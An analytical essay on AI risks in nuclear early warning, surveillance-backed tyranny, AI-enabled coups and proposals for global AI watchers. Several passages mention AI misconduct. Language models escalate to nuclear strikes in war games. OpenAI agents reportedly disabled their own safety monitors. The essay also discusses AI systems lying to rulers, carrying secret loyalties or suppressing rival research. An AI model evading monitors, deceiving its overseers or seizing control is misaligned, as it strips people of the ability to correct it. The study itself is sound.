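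A mobile launcher can drive away while a missile is in flight, so an attacker who knows where it is may still miss. RAND estimated that with a ten-minute flight, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher, even with good tracking. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take 300 warheads. If a launcher can drive in any direction, halving the flight time cuts the area it could reach to a quarter. Cruise missiles fired from nearby would therefore need only one or two warheads per launcher, and from very close range even conventional weapons might work.

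Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers. Governments can see some forces near their borders more easily than they can inspect software. Without an agreement, moving the weapons closer during a crisis could cause the launch that the attacker wanted to prevent.

Experts at the workshops disagreed about whether AI could find the launchers. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on AI that generates fake images, thought states could always fool the tracking software. Others doubted that even advanced AI could tell real launchers from decoys. Officials at a later workshop preferred to attack the sensors and communications the AI relied on. This might protect the launchers, but blinding a rival's satellites in a crisis could look like the start of a war.

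Image recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so the argument that software couldn't pick out a launcher is weaker now. But better software doesn't keep a sensor above every road or make missiles fly faster. Geist and Lohn mention that AI could bring breakthroughs in hunting submarines, but their calculations cover only land-based launchers. Submarines are also harder to detect because seawater blocks light and most radio waves. A country with a few hidden submarines could retaliate even if it lost all its land-based launchers.

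Fear of tracking can also make false alarms more dangerous. Geist and Lohn think Russia reinvested in large missiles in fixed silos partly because it worried about American tracking. Those missiles might have to be launched before enemy warheads arrived, and a government that plans to launch this quickly has to rely on its warning system being right.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI might also advise leaders on how to respond to a warning. Researchers have tested language models by having them play national leaders in simplified conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate.

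Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn they assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The action could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent it had done so.

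At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning or a large nuclear campaign, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
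|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

The effect of deadlines is the most worrying result for a warning system. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A ministry that tested such a model only in crises without deadlines could conclude that it was cautious. The models' forecasts also failed at critical moments. In one game, Gemini's output included a warning that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might conceal a real nuclear strike, but still forecast that GPT-5.2 would not launch one. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike shortly afterwards.

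These games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real command centre. The states were fictional, and in some scenarios the models were told that an opportunity might never come again. If a model launched on the last turn, there were no later turns in which its country could suffer the consequences. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

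Payne also had no human players for comparison. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Payne's results are more useful as a reason to test AI advisers under time pressure than as an estimate of the chance of war.

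### How better warning could prevent a war

AI could also make false alarms less common. Geist and Lohn argue that more reliable early warning would reduce the risk of launching in response to a false alarm. One way to make warnings more reliable is to check them against a second view, which an AI could do in seconds. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not interfere with both views at once.

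AI could give leaders more time to decide by helping officers check warnings faster. Suppose a warning arrives 15 minutes before impact and officers need eight minutes to check it. If an AI helped them finish in two, leaders would have 13 minutes to decide instead of seven. This would help only if leaders used the extra time to look for mistakes, and if the military didn't shorten its procedures because the AI was faster.

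Better intelligence might also reduce tension before a crisis. If neither side could prepare an attack in secret, both might feel safe with fewer weapons. Geist and Lohn think this would require both sides to have similar abilities and peaceful intentions. They also expect the period just after a new ability arrives to be the most dangerous, because people will not yet know how it fails.

The value of better warning depends partly on whether a country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. If its submarines would survive, its leaders can ignore a doubtful warning and still retaliate if missiles land. But if an attack would destroy all its weapons, they may feel they have to act on a 60% chance that the warning is real. For such a country, making some of its missiles harder to destroy might prevent more accidental wars than a better AI would.

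### What human control leaves open

Governments have mostly responded to these worries by promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements, and neither provides for inspections.

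The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision, so governments can still use AI for the warning and advice that come before it. The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers informing the decision, but it does not specify how much a person must understand or check. An officer who reads an AI's assessment to the president is involved, even if he does not know whether the assessment is right.

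Human control can also mean very little in practice. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would retaliate automatically if it lost contact with the country's leaders. It instead chose a version called Perimeter, which left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. Those officers would have had little outside information and nobody to ask.

More useful promises would cover what the people in charge can see and do. A government could guarantee that officers always have at least one set of sensor readings that hasn't passed through the AI. It could also let them report that they don't trust a warning and can't explain it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* notes that the 1980 checklists lacked this option, and that the officers apparently did not feel able to invent one.

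### Would this be loss of control?

If a president ordered a launch because an AI wrongly reported an attack, this would usually be a catastrophic accident rather than a loss of control of the AI. The president could have refused, and engineers could have switched the AI off. People would lose control of the missiles once they were in the air, as with any nuclear launch.

Relying on an AI warning system would be passive loss of control if the country had already dismantled its separate sensors and dismissed the analysts who could read them. Leaders would still have the authority to refuse to launch, but they would have no other way to find out whether an attack was real, and they could not safely switch the AI off.

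Accurate tracking could cause a war without anyone losing control of the AI. The system would do what its owners wanted, and both governments would choose their own actions. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring among disasters caused mainly by human decisions. The tracking would add to the risk even if the government using it never intended to attack. If that government switched it off during a crisis to calm its rival, the rival would probably have no way to check that it was off.

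## Could AI surveillance make a tyranny permanent?

A government could also use accurate monitoring against its own people. Every tyranny so far has depended on large numbers of officials, police officers and soldiers who could change sides. AI might let a ruler find opponents before they organise, and eventually rule without most of these helpers. Governments have already used surveillance software to suppress dissent, but none has come close to ruling without human helpers.

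### How tyrannies end

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. Most dictators therefore had more to fear from their generals and ministers than from crowds. These figures count leaders rather than regimes, and a coup often just replaces one dictator with another.

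The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines how totalitarian regimes ended. Such regimes try to remake how people live and think, as well as stay in power. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors didn't want to continue the killing. Economic failure alone was not enough to end these two regimes, since both were secure while millions of their people starved.

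Caplan thinks the successors softened largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from such comparisons, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals.

### The argument for permanence

The argument that AI could make a tyranny permanent has five premises:

1. A tyranny ends only if its people rebel, its own officials and soldiers turn on it, a new leader changes course, or foreigners defeat it. Economic failure works through one of these.
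2. AI monitoring can detect rebels and disloyal officials early enough to stop them.
3. AI can do the work of informers, police and soldiers, so a ruler no longer needs their loyalty.
4. AI can preserve a ruler's aims after his death.
5. No foreign power is both able and willing to bring the regime down.

If all five premises were true, the regime could last indefinitely. This would be lock-in, a political or moral order so stable that later generations cannot change it. Surveillance would make only the second premise true, while the third and fourth require AI that can govern and fight.

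Making a tyranny permanent is also much harder than making it last a long time. Suppose a dictator faces a 5% chance of forced removal each year, and AI ends every threat except foreign intervention, which accounted for about 5% of Svolik's cases. The yearly risk would fall to about 0.26%, giving the dictator and his heirs an even chance of staying in power for about 260 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the total yearly risk, including the risk from faults in the AI itself, would have to be below 0.07%.

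### Does surveillance stop protest?

The best evidence on AI and protest comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues collected records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and of almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition software in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduces protest, because people are more likely to protest in good weather and governments can't choose the weather. Simply comparing places with and without the software would have been misleading, because local governments facing more unrest bought more of it. Where they had already bought a lot, good weather led to less additional unrest than elsewhere. Companies that won these contracts also produced about 49% more software over the next two years, so repression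 helped to pay for better AI.

This is fairly good evidence that the software suppresses local protest, although its effect is hard to separate from everything else those governments did to keep order. The software did not prevent the protests against Covid lockdowns that spread across Chinese cities in November 2022. Police reportedly used phone data to find participants afterwards, but the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

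Surveillance can also provoke resistance. Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski studied secret police files from communist Poland and found that communities with more secret police officers committed less sabotage but organised more protests. Surveillance had made people angry and given them a reason to show whose side they were on. Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises some people into wanting to destroy civilisation. This is a hypothesis, as his main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel.

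### Detention by prediction in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of western China, used a system much like the first version of the alert system to decide whom to investigate. Many of those people were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch examined the police app in 2019 and found that it treated ordinary behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, as suspicious.

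According to a government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the bulletin called "education and training" and criminally detained another 706, so about two-thirds lost their freedom. The Chinese government says the centres taught job skills and prevented terrorism. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

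Officials were willing to detain thousands of people who had done nothing violent, so the platform could be useful to them without predicting accurately.

Newer AI could do more of the reading and sorting. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built it. In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described Chinese work on language models that could monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. These reports show what officials and researchers want to build, but not whether it works.

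### Can a ruler do without people?

East Germany's government knew a great deal about its opponents, but that was not enough to keep it in power. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, together about one for every 60 people. But when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

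*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this kind of restraint. Today even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government. If AI surpassed the best human experts at planning, cyberattacks and weapons development, a few people might seize power without such help, even in an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues worry in particular about leaders making AI loyal to them alone, someone building secret loyalties into it, and a small group keeping the most powerful systems to itself.

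Fewer helpers would also make a coup easier to hide. If each plotter has a 5% chance of informing on the rest, a plot that needs 50 people has about an 8% chance of staying secret, compared with about 77% for one that needs five. Monitoring could then help the winners stay in power. A president who controlled the alert system could see which officers phoned each other on the night of the coup and freeze their accounts before they agreed on a response.

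AI will probably replace informers long before it replaces soldiers. With the Stasi's ratio of watchers to citizens, a country of 100 million would need about 1.7 million people to watch the rest. Researchers paid $1 to $4 per account to identify forum users with AI. At that price, examining everyone in the country once would cost $100 million to $400 million. But the government would still need people or machines to arrest the dissidents it found.

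So far, surveillance technology has mostly created more work for police and informants. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted roughly 100,000 new security jobs advertised in Xinjiang in about a year. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance still depends heavily on human labour, and estimates that around 1% of the population may act as informants.

### Can an AI company refuse?

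A ruler who relies on AI depends on the company that makes it, unless the government has its own AI. A dispute in the United States has tested whether a company can impose limits on a government. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

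Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the law had not caught up with AI. The government could buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Department said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in it. It also said that a company should not dictate how the military operates. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about surveillance that is legal and about who sets the limits.

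On 3 March, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations allowed the Department to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Department work. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached different conclusions.

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law as "unlawful retaliation". The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

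On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Department feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and it had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The court found the fear reasonable and held that this law did not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court also found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had no connection to the company's public advocacy.

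Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on 13 November that Anthropic has challenged this ruling. The California injunction also stands, so Anthropic has won under one law and lost under the other.

The dispute suggests that a supplier's refusal is a weak check on a government that can buy from someone else, though it is not evidence that the Department planned to spy on Americans en masse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could also affect other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. An army has good reason to want software that won't refuse orders in battle. But software that never refuses would also obey an order that human officers might have resisted, as the security forces' restraint in Leipzig suggests.

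### Preserving a ruler's aims

Even a ruler with perfectly obedient machines will die, and Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian rule. He writes that better surveillance "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because the danger to the regime comes from sceptics inside the ruling party who hide their doubts until they take power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* nevertheless lists surveillance among the advances that Caplan thought could stabilise a regime. His chapter puts more weight on brain scans, genetic screening and longer lives for leaders.

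Modern AI gives some reason to revise Caplan's view of surveillance, because it can compare everything an official has written and everyone he has met over 30 years. Suppose five of a ruler's 500 senior officials are secret reformers. A monitor that catches 80% of reformers and wrongly flags 10% of loyalists would flag about 54 people, including four reformers. A ruler as ruthless as Stalin might remove all 54, which would reduce the chance of a randomly chosen successor being a reformer from 1% to about 0.2%. But no monitor could catch an official who became a reformer only after taking power.

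AI might also make human successors unnecessary. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument has three parts:

- The institution could store its founders' values in AI minds that can judge new situations, which a written constitution can't do. Copies in many places would protect those values from accidents.
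- It could keep the AIs faithful to those values by testing them, resetting them to their original state, and having many copies vote on difficult decisions.
- If it already dominated the world's economy and armies, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Voting would protect the values well if the copies failed independently. If each of nine copies had a 10% chance of drifting from the original values, a majority would drift in only about 1 in 1,100 cases. But copies of one AI would tend to share the same faults, and a new situation could mislead them all. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing the values and fending off rivals than about keeping AIs faithful to those values. They also note that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI the intended goals.

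Their claim is about what would be possible, not what is likely. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy".

### What could still bring it down

Frightened people hide their views. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found that over 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. When the survey method let them answer more anonymously, support fell to between 50% and 70%.

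Repression weakens any AI that learns from what people say, because people hide their views. The political scientist Eddie Yang found that an AI trained to censor Chinese social media was less accurate when there had been more past censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to say what they really thought. Data from freer countries improved it, so a regime that controlled the whole world would lose a useful source of training data.

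Hidden opinions are a serious problem for a ruler who needs to know whether his troops will obey. They matter less to a ruler with obedient machines, who only needs to know whether people are meeting, moving or buying weapons. He can also make people easier to predict by leaving them fewer choices. Carissa Véliz remarked in her interview with McBrien and colleagues that one way to know exactly where someone will be tomorrow is to jail them.

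Officials distort information too. When China automated its air pollution monitors, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported levels of one pollutant immediately rose by 35%, which suggests that local officials had been under-reporting it. AI could similarly bypass many of the officials who tell a ruler what he wants to hear. But the people who build the system would still have to tell him when it was failing. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, so more accurate reports might not have helped.

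A ruler also has to fear whoever runs the system. An engineer who can alter the list of suspects can protect fellow plotters or frame the ruler's allies. Dictators often divide their security forces so that no commander becomes too strong. A ruler could divide the monitoring system in the same way, but each part would then have gaps in its coverage. If the AI needed only a handful of engineers, the ruler would have fewer people to fear, but each of them would have more power.

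Foreign competition is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a tyranny could be permanent. In 2008 Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000. His guess fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country remained, so his argument depends heavily on there being other countries. 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1%.

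AI could weaken this objection even without a world government. If a country's own AI could do most of its research, the country might cut itself off from the world without falling behind. If the country also had nuclear weapons, few foreign governments would risk invading. But its rivals would have AI too, and a regime that banned any research that might change its values could still lose to one that allowed such research.

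Better information might instead make rulers more responsive, because they could address complaints before people protested. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments, and about a third responded. The counties were considerably more responsive when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials.

That result suggests that governments respond to citizens partly because they fear protest, and surveillance can remove that fear. In a 2021 study of Chinese counties, Xu Xu found that new digital surveillance led counties to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists, and provide fewer public services. A ruler with AI soldiers and AI workers would have even less reason to keep people content.

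### Would the ruler be in control?

With AI surveillance, the public could lose control to a ruler who commands the system. The ruler could lose control too, if the AI pursues its own goals or if he can no longer govern without it or check what it reports.

There is evidence that AI surveillance can support a tyranny, but not that it can make one permanent. In Xinjiang, officials used a monitoring system to take away the freedom of large numbers of people who had no effective way to object. The system served the government, which could presumably have switched it off. No regime has yet used AI to replace its soldiers or choose a successor, and the methods for preserving a ruler's aims over centuries are still only proposals.

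There is no good evidence of a ruler losing control to a surveillance system. AI agents at OpenAI disabled their own safety monitors, which shows that such a failure is conceivable, but engineers found them and no government was relying on them to stay in power. A ruler who had dismissed his human police would be in a weaker position. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI must trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time.

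If a ruler keeps enough armed people to overpower his machines, those people can also overthrow him. If he doesn't, he has no protection against an AI that lies about who is plotting against him.

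## Should an AI be built to watch over the world or over other AI systems?

Surveillance strong enough to protect a tyrant could also stop someone from releasing a home-made virus that kills millions. A few writers think preventing such attacks might make very broad monitoring worth its dangers. Their proposals include a camera on every person and an AI that would manage the world for up to 200 years. Other researchers want AI to watch only other AI systems. This would take far less power but do little about dangerous people.

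### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, or removed all the glass. Nearly everyone would have been horrified, but a few people would have used the method out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

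His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

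- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that over 99% of people strongly condemn.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

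Surveillance mainly addresses the danger from individuals and small groups. It would do less to reduce the danger from a technology that rewarded whichever state attacked first, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could as easily increase that danger as reduce it. He looks instead to global governance strong enough to restrain states.

### A camera round every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance could look like. Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than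 1% of world output.

This is roughly the national alert system with much better surveillance, and it would face the same problem because real plotters are rare. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is about the alert system's ratio of false alarms to real plotters.

Bostrom says that his hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, but that other reasons may outweigh it. The more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger that reason is. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not recommend building the Panopticon or judge whether such surveillance would be desirable overall, and he deliberately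 says little about its disadvantages. He suggests that anyone acting on these worries might start with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

Bostrom also argues that a dangerous discovery might leave governments only days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system.

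### An AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a much more active guardian. He doubted that anyone would soon learn to build a vastly superhuman AI that was reliably friendly, so he suggested first building a mildly superhuman one to keep order while people worked on the problem.

The nanny would have access to surveillance systems around the world. It would also control a huge number of robots and connect to buildings, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its goals would include helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its other goals. Goertzel would also build in several restraints:

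- The nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its goals.
- It would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

These restraints work only if the designers can already make a powerful AI keep to the goals they intend. Goertzel replies that this is much easier for an AI that doesn't radically rewrite itself, and that an AI built around fixed goals has no reason to become selfish. That is a fair answer to the worry that its goals would drift, but it doesn't help if the designers specified the goals badly, because the first restraint would then preserve their mistake. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect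 solution. He relies on the nanny's open-mindedness, but admits that it might also misinterpret the goal of being open-minded.

The restraint against doing what most people would oppose has a similar weakness, because the nanny AI would itself predict what they would oppose. Even if it predicted honestly, it could still ruin the lives of a small minority whom most people disliked.

The handover would also pass control to another AI rather than back to people, which makes it less reassuring. Until then, the nanny would have to prevent technologies that threatened its work. A more intelligent AI is an obvious example, so the nanny might suppress the research that the handover depends on. The restraints would also need a yearly chance of failure below about 1 in 1,900 to have a 90% chance of holding for 200 years. A few years of testing could not establish that the failure rate was that low.

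Goertzel considered the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when people could no longer undo the launch, and replied only "Oops." He found the idea of an AI nanny odious, but presented it as something to analyse and compare with the alternatives.

### AI police

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin accepts that a superintelligent nanny would bring back the control problem. He describes a less intelligent version, in which narrow AI, limited to particular tasks, would help a global police force find and stop terrorists and anyone building a forbidden AI. Its power would come from enormous amounts of data and the backing of a state. The police would install monitoring software in every research centre capable of dangerous work and look for early signs of such work elsewhere.

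Such a force would need authority everywhere, and Turchin thinks countries are unlikely to grant it voluntarily. In the route he considers most logical, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, takes over the world, and then sets up the police. He writes that this plan "is not what we recommend" and could be dangerous and immoral. The advantage might last no more than a year, and a government that overestimated it could start a world war. A government that succeeded would more likely be pursuing nationalist aims than trying to prevent disasters. Turchin still concludes that this approach could be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence.

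Less intelligent software would be easier to test and less able to deceive its operators. But the people in charge of it would have just as much power over everyone else, and Robodebt showed that a system needs little intelligence to do harm. Turchin also worries about a blind spot at the centre, where the police would have to watch their own leaders. He suggests that a less centralised system might avoid this, but doesn't work out how.

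Merely discussing such plans could be harmful. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) warn in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that the idea of using the first advanced AI to take over the world gives people a motive to turn AI into a weapon.

### How many people want mass destruction?

Very few people want to kill millions, and most of them wouldn't know how. Terrorists with political demands may prefer to negotiate, or need to leave their own supporters alive. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If making a weapon required skills that only one person in 100,000 had, and those skills were unrelated to the wish to use it, probably none of the 8,000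 could make one, whereas all of them could make a weapon that anyone could produce in a kitchen.

The danger depends heavily on how easy the technology becomes. Groups can recruit people with the skills they lack. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Reducing the number of would-be attackers might help little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers changes that number by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% of a range of six powers and 10% of a range of three.

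The same reasoning applies to surveillance, although Bostrom doesn't make this calculation. A system that stopped 99% of attackers would reduce their number by two powers of ten. If the range covered six powers of ten, that would remove only about a third of the risk. Stopping 990 of 1,000 plotters would be a great success if each could destroy one city, but it would achieve almost nothing if any of the remaining ten could kill everybody.

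### Could better defences work instead?

Vaccines, air filters and early detection of outbreaks could make a home-made virus much less deadly without anyone watching what people do at home. Bostrom supports such work, and more generally favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But he doubts these measures would be enough if destroying things remained easier than protecting them, as may be the case with nuclear weapons.

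In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) also argues that markets supply too little safety, because a company that makes the world safer can't charge everyone who benefits. He suggests correcting this with new financial instruments or a tax on the dangers that AI companies create.

Each defence protects against only some dangers, whereas surveillance could in principle catch many kinds of plot. But defences such as vaccines and air filters also work against people whom surveillance has not detected. If a vaccine programme fails, the air filters still work, and neither gives a government new power over its opponents.

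### Could a watcher be safe from its owners?

AI might help make a tyranny permanent, and a worldwide monitoring system would leave no free country to oppose it. Bostrom's main answer is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose.

Suppose five bodies must all agree before the system can start, and a would-be tyrant has a 10% chance of controlling each. If those chances were independent, he would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling all five. But if he could appoint the heads of all five, the extra bodies would add little protection. Requiring all five to agree also makes the system less dependable in an emergency. If each body independently had a 5% chance of refusing or failing to answer in time, the system would fail to start about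 23% of the time.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it would protect people's freedoms while detecting catastrophic threats. He finds it surprising how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know about people. Most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight, so he thinks designers have many obvious improvements left to try. He offers no design yet, and the comparison with companies is limited because, as he notes, Apple doesn't have the power of life and death over its customers.

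### When would a watcher reduce the total risk?

Suppose the world faces a risk *p* of catastrophe this century. A watcher removes a share *r* of that risk but adds a new risk *q*, from tyranny, war or its own faults. If the risks are small enough to add, the total changes from *p* to *p* − *rp* + *q*. The watcher therefore helps only if *rp* is greater than *q*. These invented numbers show how easily the answer can change:

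| Case | Risk without the watcher (*p*) | Share removed (*r*) | Risk added (*q*) | Total with the watcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12% | 1/3 | 2% | 10% |
| The world is less vulnerable | 3% | 1/3 | 2% | 4% |
| Plotters can usually evade it | 12% | 1/10 | 2% | 12.8% |
| The watcher is more dangerous | 12% | 1/3 | 5% | 13% |

The watcher reduces the risk only in the first case. Someone who thinks *p* is high and someone who thinks *q* is high can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about everything else.

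The comparison also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, but not from a permanent tyranny. If we counted the watcher's failures as three times as bad, *rp* would have to exceed 3*q*, and even the starting case would not meet that condition.

Bostrom argues that if governments don't build a careful system in calm times, they may build a worse one in a panic. The table leaves out this argument for the watcher. If there were a 30% chance of this happening and the hasty system added a 10% risk, not building the careful system would carry a 3% risk, which is more than the 2% that building it would add. But this assumes that a panicking government wouldn't take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

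Smaller systems weaken the case for a universal one. Suppose 40% of the 12% risk comes from biology, and monitoring only laboratories and DNA suppliers would remove a third of that biological risk while adding a new risk of 0.1%. The total risk would fall to 10.5%. Extending the monitoring to everyone would lower the total by only another half a percentage point, and would raise it if *q* were above 2.5%.

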